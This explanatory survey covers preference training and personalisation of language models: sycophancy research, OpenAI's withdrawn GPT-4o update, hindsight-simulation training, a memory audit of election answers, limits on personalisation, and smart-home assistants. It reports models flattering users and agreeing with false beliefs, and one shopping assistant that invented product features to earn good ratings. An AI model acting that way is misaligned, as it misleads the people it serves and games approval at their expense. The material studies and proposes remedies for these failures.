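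The logarithmic trend is more informative than these numbers, which are not a practical guide. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so it can show how many examples are enough but not how many are necessary, and a model can probably learn a single value from far fewer than 1,530 statements. The guarantee also holds only with a certain probability. At 875 examples, the simplified theorem's lower limit on that probability is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size.

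Experiments support the claim that a model learns more slowly when it is trained on more values at once. Im and Li used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 values from an Anthropic dataset. After the same number of steps, the margins were smaller when there were more values. Across three models, a linear fit on the number of values explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in error on new statements. The Llama model's representations of different values were also nearly at right angles to each other once Im and Li had removed what the representations all had in common.

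The theorem covers single-token answers and assumes every statement has one correct response. "Diverse values" therefore means values on many separate topics, not disagreement about the same one. If half the raters want the model to endorse safe investments and half want it to endorse gambles, their labels cancel out, and collecting more labels doesn't help. The same happens with tipping if the data mixes raters from New York and Tokyo without recording which city each prompt is about.

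## What happens when a user's preference conflicts with a norm or with the facts?

Suppose a man with flu tells an assistant that antibiotics should clear it up. They won't, because flu is a virus. The assistant could correct him, or it could agree and list some common antibiotics, and he may well prefer the second answer. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. Preference training encourages it if people choose the agreeable answer often enough.

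### How training amplifies agreement

If 55% of raters choose the answer that agrees with the man, the Bradley-Terry model scores it log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 points higher than the other answer. If the reference policy agrees with him 20% of the time, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, which raises agreement to 65%. If 45% of raters had chosen the agreeable answer, training would have cut agreement to 3%.

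Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general rule. When the KL penalty is strong, training changes the rate of agreement with a false belief by roughly

p(1 − p) · g / β

where p is how often the reference policy agrees, and g is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. At β = 1 the example gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.032, a rise of about three percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) protects a model that is sure of its facts. If the reference policy agreed with the man only once in 1,000 answers, even training at β = 0.1 would raise that to just 0.7%.

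Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours correction, because strong preferences affect the average reward more than weak ones. For example, 55% of raters might choose the agreeable answer in each of nine comparisons, but only 5% in a tenth, where agreeing is plainly dangerous. The average log-odds of choosing the agreeable answer is then −0.11, so correcting answers score higher on average. When the KL penalty is weak, this average doesn't reliably predict whether training will favour correction, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others.

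Shapira and colleagues measured this gap in public reward models, using questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the team generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

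Shapira and colleagues' remedy subtracts λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the flu example, λ = 0.20 cancels the agreeing answer's lead in reward, and agreement stays at 20%. They proved that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is closest to the one ordinary RLHF produces. But the remedy leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before RLHF, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. They did not train a model this way.

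### Do raters prefer agreement?

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Many researchers have since blamed preference data for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, checked this in three public datasets. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The last two columns show how often the chosen answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less.

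| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | False claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement is real but weak, and much of it is harmless because the user was right. The large figure for Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when judging answers to their own questions than when judging answers to someone else's. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence for the conjecture.

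Preference training may not be the main source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The table shows the average results for the three models.

| Test | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
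| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect on flattery. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, a later training stage that used automatically checked rewards caused the biggest rise in agreement with the user's opinions.

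This evidence weakens the usual explanation that sycophancy comes from human raters, but doesn't refute it. The chosen answers in all three models' preference data were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones by the team's internal measure. Much of the fine-tuning data was also written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning may therefore have started with human raters.

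Replacing the raters with written principles doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model on each rubric, and another on a rubric for the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the models trained on the attractive values and 36.9% in those trained on the opposites. The gap is small, and the team had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

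### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April staff could see a problem, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

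The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

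OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but a hypothetical example shows how a modest change in them can alter which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points, but changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

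OpenAI's tests missed the problem because they relied on much the same kind of approval. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

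OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add more personalisation, though personalisation carries its own risk.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy is still common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies and reported that every one offered more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it, though newer models were no worse than older ones. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models abandoned 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgments when a user insisted on something false. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

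Measured rates of sycophancy depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points to research in which sycophancy changed substantially when the user phrased a claim as a question instead of an assertion. It also cites the concern that the automated judges behind most scores have never been compared with human judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did compare theirs, and it agreed with people on about 92% of nearly 400 examples.

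To measure how information about the user changes a model's answers, researchers wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each inviting the model to endorse a doubtful claim. They sent the messages to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the sender. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase was as large for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones.

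The models differed from one another by far more than this, with inappropriate agreement ranging from 0.2% to 48% without a profile. Adding a profile raised the rate by 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a developer can apparently train a model to use a profile without deferring to it. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who showed the least interest in being contradicted, compared with 14% from people who seemed open to disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, because real memories are sparser and messier than these profiles.

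### Approval now and benefit later

A user can like an answer that later harms them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. If the assistant claims that one does, it will get a good rating at the end of the conversation, because the customer only finds out the truth after the television arrives.

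The team measured true benefit separately from satisfaction. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something unsuitable scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 item would have been suitable scores 0.8. With ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose throughout training while true benefit fell below zero. The model had learned to invent good features and leave out bad ones.

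Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) changes when the rater gives the feedback:

1. The assistant talks to a customer, who decides whether to buy.
2. A second language model simulates what happens next, for instance that the television turns out not to be 8K.
3. The rater sees this outcome and then says which of two conversations was better.
4. The developer trains on these choices with PPO or DPO as usual.

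In ordinary RLHF the rater has to guess the outcome, and the assistant can influence that guess by exaggerating. In RLHS the outcome comes from a simulation that doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating doesn't improve the rating, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

A large Llama model played both customer and rater during training, but Liang and colleagues tested the two resulting assistants on 200 people. Each person questioned one assistant about products in an imaginary shop, decided whether to buy, and rated the service before and after learning how the purchase had turned out.

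| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row helps to explain OpenAI's mistake. The two assistants' immediate ratings were about the same, so anyone who compared them by those ratings might have released the one that misled its customers.

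The method suits shopping because the outcome arrives quickly and is easy to judge. Simulating the next five years for someone who asks whether to leave a job is mostly guesswork. Feedback given in hindsight also protects only the user. The business owner in the earlier example, who wanted an invented customer testimonial, might be just as pleased with it a month later, even though it deceived everyone who read it.

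### Memory and election questions

Personal information can also shift a model's answer to a question that has no single correct answer. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit by Princeton University researchers in the last days before the American midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

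Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from this ordinary variation. If an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.6 points on average, and two answers with the same setting differed by 0.5, the effect of memory would be 0.1 points.

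The actual effect was about that size, 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources.

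A few individual changes were much larger. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. A Republican in Ohio who asked about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. The Republican's answer with memory was closer to the user's party and also more balanced, so shifting towards the user does not always make an answer less neutral.

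The researchers call these results preliminary. The participants had agreed to install an extension and came from only five states, and AI systems did all the scoring. The evidence that memory shifts answers towards people's own party is statistically weaker than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all. The audit did not test whether the answers were accurate or changed anyone's vote. Its great strength is that it measured a real product with people's real histories.

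### Three ways to limit personalisation

Suppose a woman asks an assistant how much ibuprofen she can take for back pain and says she doesn't want warnings. Last month she mentioned that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner that raises the risk of serious bleeding when combined with ibuprofen. The table gives three possible answers, with invented numbers for how much she would like each one and how unsafe it is.

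| Answer | Value to her | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| A. The usual dose and nothing else | 3 | +2 |
| B. The usual dose, and one sentence telling her to ask her doctor first because of the warfarin | 2 | −1 |
| C. The same as B, with a page of general warnings | 0 | −2 |

A model trained only on her preferences would give answer A.

A developer can prevent this with a fixed order of authority. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those above the user's wishes. It also contains defaults that users may change. Developers can train a model to follow such an order by using preference pairs in which the chosen answer obeys the higher-ranking instruction. If a fixed rule requires the assistant to mention dangerous drug interactions, the assistant still follows her wish on everything the rule leaves open, so it drops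 the general warnings but keeps the sentence about warfarin, as in answer B. If the rule is only a default, she can switch it off and get answer A. The model also has to recognise that the rule applies, which training makes likely but not certain.

Another approach puts safety into the training objective as a separate constraint. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had raters compare each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model r on the first set of judgments and a cost model c on the second, with positive costs for unsafe answers. The policy then solves

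maximise E[ r(x,y) ] subject to E[ c(x,y) ] ≤ 0

In practice, training maximises E[ r − λc ]. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so nobody has to decide in advance how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty has the same form, with agreement as the cost.

The original method uses one reward for everybody, but a developer could replace it with the woman's own values. If her request were the only one in training and there were no KL penalty, the best policy would give her answer A one third of the time and B two thirds. The average cost would be ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0, which just meets the limit, and the average value would be 2.33, compared with 2 for always giving B. A constraint on the average therefore lets safe answers offset dangerous ones. *Safe RLHF* includes an adjustable limit, and if it were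 lowered to −1, the best policy would always give B.

The strictest approach applies her preferences only within a permitted set of answers, S(x):

maximise E[ r_u(x,y) ] over answers y in S(x)

Guan and colleagues describe personalised alignment this way, with universal values setting the boundaries and personal preferences deciding what happens inside them. If the set of allowed answers contains only those with a cost of zero or less, A is excluded and B is chosen, however much the user values A. The weak point is the test of what belongs in the set, because training will favour any answer that she likes and the test wrongly accepts, such as one that mentions warfarin so vaguely that she doesn't notice.

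All three approaches work here only if the assistant remembers that she takes warfarin. Otherwise she looks like a healthy adult with a sore back, and answer A might count as safe. Switching memory off would remove one cause of sycophancy, but the assistant would then have no reason to warn her.

### How wide should the bounds be?

One argument for giving the user wide freedom is that it is her own back. Adults often take informed risks with their own health, and an assistant wastes a nurse's time when it repeats a leaflet she has read many times. It also matters who sets the limits. Guan and colleagues note that central control over a model's aims can impose its makers' values on every user. A company also has its own reasons to be cautious, such as fear of lawsuits, that may have little to do with what is good for her.

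The case for bounds is strongest when the user doesn't know what she is giving up. Someone who asks for no warnings is probably thinking of the ones she has already heard. She can't have decided to ignore an interaction with warfarin that nobody has told her about. Customers in the RLHS study were also satisfied until they learned what they had bought. Some requests also put other people at risk without their consent.

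In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) take a position between the two. They expect personalisation to make models more useful and give people more control, but also to increase over-reliance, threaten privacy and deepen polarisation. They propose three levels of rules. The law sets limits that nobody can change, the provider may add its own, and users decide the rest. This scheme establishes who may overrule whom, but not how much the provider should let users decide. The examples here suggest letting a user decide nearly everything about form, such as length, tone and repetition, but giving her much less control over whether she hears a fact that would change her decision.

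It is harder to set a limit that prevents the gradual narrowing of the views people see. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, raise the concern that a chatbot which infers its users' politics could create an echo chamber. A single model for everyone also narrows the range of views, because preference training tends to give all users the majority's answer. Personalisation restores variety across the population, but each person may still see only their own view. Answers that set out both views would avoid this, though a user who dislikes such answers will teach the system to stop giving them.

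The Princeton audit found a small shift in single answers, and nobody yet knows whether such shifts add up over years of use. If they do, none of the three approaches would detect it, because each evaluates one answer at a time and would pass an answer that leans a tenth of a point towards the user's party.

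## Have these methods worked in smart homes and other connected devices?

A language model that runs a connected home outputs commands, such as setting the bedroom air conditioner to 24°C. A bad command can make a room uncomfortable, so it is harder to ignore than a bad sentence. Commands also have to be valid for the device and come in the right order. For example, a curtain has no temperature setting, and a smart power outlet has to be on before the air conditioner plugged into it can start.

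The feedback also differs, because people rarely compare two device actions side by side and pick the better one. Instead, they turn the heating down, accept a suggestion in an app or do nothing. This behaviour is free to collect, but it shows only what people did, not why they did it or what they would have rejected. Someone who turns off the heating at noon may be too warm, going out or worried about the bill. DPO needs a rejected action for every chosen one, so a developer who wants to train on a device log has to supply the rejected actions.

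### Making preference pairs from a device log

*DevPiolt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for Xiaomi Home, the app that controls household devices from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The app had 113 million monthly users in June 2025. DevPiolt reads a user's recent operations, a list of her devices, the time, and sensor readings such as room temperature. It then suggests an operation, such as closing the bedroom curtains at night, and the app carries it out if she accepts.

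The team started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and first trained it on operations from users' logs, sampled 45,000 at a time. They mixed in an equal amount of general text so that the model would keep its other knowledge. The model learned to predict each action from what came before it:

loss = −log P(action | earlier operations, time, environment)

If the model gives the user's actual next action a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61, and at 40% it is 0.92. This stage teaches the model which operations go together and which values a device accepts, but not how to make a suggestion.

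For that, the team fine-tuned an adapter on 15,000 operations that people had annotated by hand. The prompt now included the user's devices. The model wrote the action in a fixed form (room, device, setting, value) and then a sentence describing it. Writing the action first gave an exact-match accuracy of 44.3%, compared with 42.4% when the sentence came first. The action specifies the device and the temperature, which a sentence like "cool the bedroom" leaves open.

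The last training stage was DPO, on pairs built from about 9,000 interactions over two weeks. The chosen action in each pair is what the user really did. The rejected action comes from one of two rules:

- **Time of day.** An action counts as rejected if the user has no record of doing it within an hour of that time.
- **Reversal.** An action counts as rejected if it is the reverse of something the user did with the same device in the last ten minutes. For devices that people switch often, such as lights, the limit is two minutes.

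Both rules are based on suggestions that users rejected. For example, users often accepted suggestions about curtains in the morning and at night but rejected them during the day.

Suppose Ana switches off the bedroom air conditioner at 10:00 p.m. and closes the curtains at 10:05. The chosen action is closing the curtains. Turning the air conditioner back on would reverse what she did five minutes earlier, so it can serve as the rejected action. Say the fine-tuned model, which is the reference policy here, gives these actions probabilities of 20% and 10%, and training changes them to 40% and 1%. With β = 0.1, the margin in the DPO loss is

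0.1 × [ log(0.40/0.20) − log(0.01/0.10) ] = 0.1 × (0.69 + 2.30) = 0.30

The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. It would fall by the same amount if the probability of suggesting the curtains stayed at 20% and that of suggesting the air conditioner dropped to 0.5%. A pair like this can therefore teach the model what not to suggest without teaching it anything about what Ana wants.

DevPiolt also withholds suggestions that the model is unsure about. It computes a confidence score from the probabilities that the model gave to the device, the setting and the value, and shows the suggestion only if the score is above 0.7. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 give

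0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.825

so the user would see this suggestion even though the model is unsure of the exact value. The full system adds several refinements. It drops a suggestion at once if the model is too unsure of the device, and it lowers the threshold by 10% for numerical settings such as temperature, which are harder to predict.

### How much did DPO add?

Wang and colleagues tested the model on 4,882 labelled operations. An exact match means the model predicted the room, device, setting and value of the user's action. The loose score also accepts near misses, such as a temperature within 20% of the right one. The rule score gives partial credit when the model gets some of several operations right, and deducts 0.1 for suggesting the opposite of what the user did.

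| Model | Exact match | Loose score | Rule score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no extra training | 32.04 | 44.05 | 41.92 |
| With fine-tuning | 42.36 | 56.12 | 51.23 |
| With pre-training on logs as well | 43.57 | 56.99 | 52.74 |
| With DPO as well | 44.33 | 57.49 | 53.03 |

Fine-tuning on annotated examples produced most of the improvement. DPO added 0.76 percentage points to exact-match accuracy, or about 37 of the 4,882 operations. An accuracy near 44% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain is no larger than ordinary sampling error. Comparing the two models case by case might reveal a reliable difference, but the team reports no such comparison.

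Exact-match accuracy is also a poor measure of whether DPO stopped annoying suggestions, which was the purpose of the preference pairs. It gives zero both to a wrong but harmless suggestion and to one that turns the air conditioner back on. The rule score penalises opposite actions, but only lightly, and it rose by just 0.29 points.

The complete model did much better than GPT-4o, which matched 33.4% of the operations exactly without special training for the task, and a conventional recommendation model, which matched 20.0%. DevPiolt's accuracy varied widely with the number and type of devices. It was 68.7% for people with one to five devices and 27.6% for those with more than twenty, who presumably have the most use for automation. It was 77.7% for cameras, which people can only switch on or off, and 38.6% for lights, which also have modes and brightness levels.

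DevPiolt ran in the Xiaomi Home app for a quarter, serving 255,000 users and generating 326,000 suggestions a day. Wang and colleagues report that device coverage rose by 21.6% and the acceptance rate by 29.1%. They don't say what they compared the system with, how they assigned users or what the acceptance rate was at the start.

These gains are for the whole system, and the confidence threshold alone could raise acceptance a lot. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, and users would accept 40% of the 60 it is most confident about and 10% of the other 40. If the app shows all of them, users accept 28%. If it shows only the confident ones, they accept 40%, a relative rise of 43% from the same model. In the team's own tests, acceptance rose and fewer suggestions appeared as the threshold went up. To measure the effect of DPO, a trial would have to give some users the system with DPO and others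 the same system without it.

The team also examined 50 suggestions that users had disliked during one week. They sorted the causes into six groups:

- suggestions that covered only part of what the user did
- unclear descriptions, such as "turn off the light" without naming the room
- missing sensor data, as when the system suggested turning off the lights with somebody in the room
- bad timing, such as turning on all the lights in the daytime
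- too little history
- unreasonable suggestions, such as turning off the air conditioner in a hot room

The last two groups made up more than 45% of the cases, and bad timing was the rarest cause. The team credits DPO for how rare bad timing was, which is plausible because one of DPO's rules is about timing. But they had no sample from before DPO to compare with, and the threshold had already removed the least certain suggestions.

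### Whose preferences does DevPiolt learn?

Every user gets the same weights, so the model doesn't need to store anything about Ana in particular, although the team describes the DPO stage as learning specific users' preferences. Her habits enter through the prompt, which contains her recent operations, and through the time-of-day rule, which checks her own log rather than an average across all users.

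The simplest lesson for the model to learn from these pairs, across thousands of users, is to suggest what the history in the prompt shows the user doing at this time of day, and not to undo what the user has just done. DPO therefore teaches something closer to general good behaviour for a home assistant than to any one user's taste. The suggestions can still be personal, as with few-shot preference optimisation, because two people with different histories get different ones.

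Swapping two users' histories and measuring how far accuracy falls would be one way to test how personal the suggestions are. The closest published tests varied the length of the history instead. A moderate length worked best, which suggests that the model uses the history, but not that DPO taught it to.

The rules can also mislabel what people want. Suppose Ben opens his curtains by hand at seven every morning. The app has no record of this, so the time-of-day rule can mark "open the curtains" at seven as something he dislikes. Wang and colleagues blame missing records for some of the bad suggestions, but missing records can also put wrong labels into the training data. The rule also treats anything new as unwanted. If Ben has never used his humidifier in the evening, a suggestion to try it counts as rejected, even though he might like it. A system that learns only from what people already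 do will struggle to suggest useful things they haven't tried.

### A robot that learns from majority preferences

Research on household robots also confuses personal taste with common convention. In *LLM-Personalize*, Han, McInroe and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to plan for a simulated robot that tidies a house. They point out that one household may want a coffee mug on the dining table, while another may want it in a kitchen cabinet. The robot explores the rooms, looks for misplaced objects and moves them. It gets a reward of +1 for putting an object in a correct place and −1 for picking up one that was already in a correct place.

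Training has two stages. First, the model learns to imitate example plans from a program that has access to the correct places. In the second stage, which the team calls self-training, the model makes its own plans, and the team fine-tunes it on those that earn a positive reward. This second stage can be repeated.

Han and colleagues decided against DPO because their preference data did not pair good plans with bad ones and the online service they used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 did not allow a custom loss. Self-training learns from the good plans and discards the rest.

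They measured success as the increase in correctly placed objects, divided by the number of misplaced objects at the start. In one episode, the robot started with two objects correctly placed and five misplaced, and ended with six correctly placed and one misplaced, which gives (6 − 2)/5 = 80%. A robot that makes the house untidier gets a negative score. The table shows the average score on new tasks in four simulated homes.

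| Training | Home 1 | Home 2 | Home 3 | Home 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.6% | −9.8% | −4.0% | −30.2% |
| Imitation | 17.6% | 12.6% | 24.3% | 25.7% |
| One round of self-training | 25.8% | 21.7% | 41.4% | 10.2% |
| Two rounds of self-training | 29.6% | 25.2% | 43.3% | 20.4% |

Training helped in every home, though in the fourth the robot did best after imitation alone. Each home had only five test tasks, with five attempts at each. Before training, the model often produced plans that the robot couldn't carry out, for instance because it got an object's name wrong. Imitation largely fixed this, so part of the improvement is unrelated to preferences.

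The correct places come from *Housekeep*, an earlier dataset for which Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) asked 372 people where objects belong in a tidy house, collecting ten opinions for each combination of object and room. A place counts as correct if more than half of the annotators chose it. If six of the ten would keep cereal in a cupboard and four on the counter, the cupboard is correct in every simulated house, and the robot gets no reward for leaving the cereal on the counter.

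The robot therefore learned what most people consider tidy. This is a sensible default for a new robot, but it did not learn any household's own preferences. Kant and colleagues found that people agreed least about fruit, medicines and packaged food, so a robot would most need to learn its own family's preferences for these items, but majority labels remove that information.

### Keeping preferences outside the weights

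Several smart-home systems do no preference training. They store information about the user as text or tables and add it to a general language model's prompt when it is relevant.

Rey-Jouanchicot, Bottaro and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for enhanced personalised user experience in Smart Homes*, argue that fine-tuning on preferences is impractical because the model would need more training each time a preference changed. This is a good argument against training a separate model for each user, but a weaker one against a shared model like DevPiolt, which can pick up a user's new habit from the history in its prompt.

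Their own system keeps a list of sentences, each labelled as a rule, a preference or a generality, in that order of importance. A program also filters the possible actions before the model sees them. The model can turn on only devices that are in the user's room or serve the whole house, but it can turn off any device that is on. The ranking and the filter correspond to two of the limits on personalisation discussed in the previous section, an order of authority and a permitted set.

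The team tested it on 11 scripted situations and graded each response from 0 to 2. On a dark day, for example, opening the curtains earned 2 points and turning on a light earned 1. Adding preferences raised the average grade of a small 7-billion-parameter model by up to 52.3%. With preferences, the small model also did 26.4% better than larger models without them. The test shows that a model can follow written preferences, but because the researchers wrote both the preferences and the grades, it doesn't measure whether residents would like the results.

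SAGE (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) stores a user's past commands and feedback, summarises them each day and combines the summaries into a profile. If someone says "put on the game by the dresser", the model searches this memory for her favourite team, and asks her if it finds nothing. It then looks up the channel, uses a photograph to identify which television she means and switches it on. The researchers found that a model with the option to ask questions tended to ask too many, so they had to discourage it through the prompt.

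With GPT-4, SAGE completed 75% of 50 test tasks, while two simpler systems completed about 30%. A program ran the tests without users, placing the relevant memories in SAGE, giving it a command and checking the devices afterwards. Much of the gap reflects SAGE's better information, because the simpler systems had no access to the memories or photographs.

IoTGPT, a newer system, stores preferences as conditions in a room instead of settings on a device. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses six conditions: temperature, brightness, humidity, noise, air quality and security. A language model reads the log of device use and fills in a table for each kind of situation. If somebody sets the air conditioner to 20°C whenever she goes to bed, the model records in the table for sleeping that she likes a low temperature. In a house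 with only a fan, the system can then turn up the fan, although she has never used one. SAGE's memories of air-conditioner settings would be less useful there.

The model divides a request such as "make the bedroom ready for sleep" into smaller tasks, translates each into device commands with the values left blank, and fills in the blanks from the table. The user can review and correct the result, and her corrections update the stored preferences without any retraining.

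Fifteen people, aged 24 to 32, compared IoTGPT with SAGE and with Sasha, an earlier system that had no personalisation until the team added the device log to its prompt. Each system handled eight requests in one simulated home, then handled them again after some of the devices had changed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the device settings matched the user's preferences.

| System | Original devices | Changed devices |
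|---|---|---|
| Sasha | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| SAGE | 3.04 | 3.18 |
| IoTGPT | 6.02 | 5.57 |

The participants rated the systems against invented preferences rather than their own. Collecting a device log from each person would have taken too long, so the team had GPT-4o invent 100 interactions. IoTGPT turned these into its tables, and the participants learned what the tables contained before they rated the systems. They were in effect checking each system against IoTGPT's interpretation of the log, while the other two systems had only the log. If IoTGPT had misinterpreted it, nobody would have noticed, and a system that interpreted it correctly could have been rated lower. The gap in ratings is large enough that IoTGPT probably does follow a given set of preferences better, but the study did not test whether it can work out a real person's preferences.

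The same participants also tried to set up automations in three everyday scenes, such as preparing a room for watching films. SAGE failed in the two harder scenes because it carried out an action immediately instead of waiting for the event that should trigger it. One participant complained that the system had suddenly turned the television's volume up to 100. Yu and colleagues describe this as a risk of relying too heavily on a language model, but they acknowledge that their own system also has no automatic limit and relies on the user to catch such commands. A fixed maximum volume would prevent this more reliably than preference training.

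IoTGPT's tables also can't settle conflicts between one person's wishes, because they record a level for each condition but not how much each condition matters to that person. Someone who likes a cool, quiet bedroom may have to choose between the two because the air conditioner is noisy. The system turns it on anyway, since its information about the device doesn't include the noise. Preference pairs are good at capturing this kind of trade-off, and a few real choices between a cooler room and a quieter one would show how the person weighs the two.

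### Heating that learns from its occupants

Heating systems act without asking first, so a mistake can last for hours. They are also well suited to learning from behaviour, because people correct them at the thermostat.

*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) tests a controller that learns from these corrections. The controller codes feedback as −1, 0 or 1 and counts silence as mild approval. It kept occupied rooms comfortable with few corrections, even when its predictions of who would be at home were imperfect. It still did reasonably well without occupancy information by relying on past feedback. But the occupants were simulated, with a preferred temperature of 22°C.

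Real people's silence is harder to interpret. Suppose a woman prefers 22°C but gets up to change the thermostat only when the room falls below 20°C. At 20.5°C she does nothing, and the controller records this as mild approval. If its reward also includes saving energy, it will tend to settle just above 20°C, where she is uncomfortable but not enough to get up. Judged by how rarely she corrects it, the controller would appear to work very well. She may also do nothing because she is asleep, is out, or has given up on the thermostat.

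A system that controls temperature needs both accurate predictions of comfort and a policy for acting on them. Ihianle et al. (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, built personal models of thermal preference from measurements of people's bodies and surroundings, and compared three kinds of reinforcement-learning controller across 14 participants. The choice of controller affected the results much more than the choice of measurements used in the preference model. One controller adjusted the temperature readily and favoured comfort, while another intervened as little as possible and saved the most energy.

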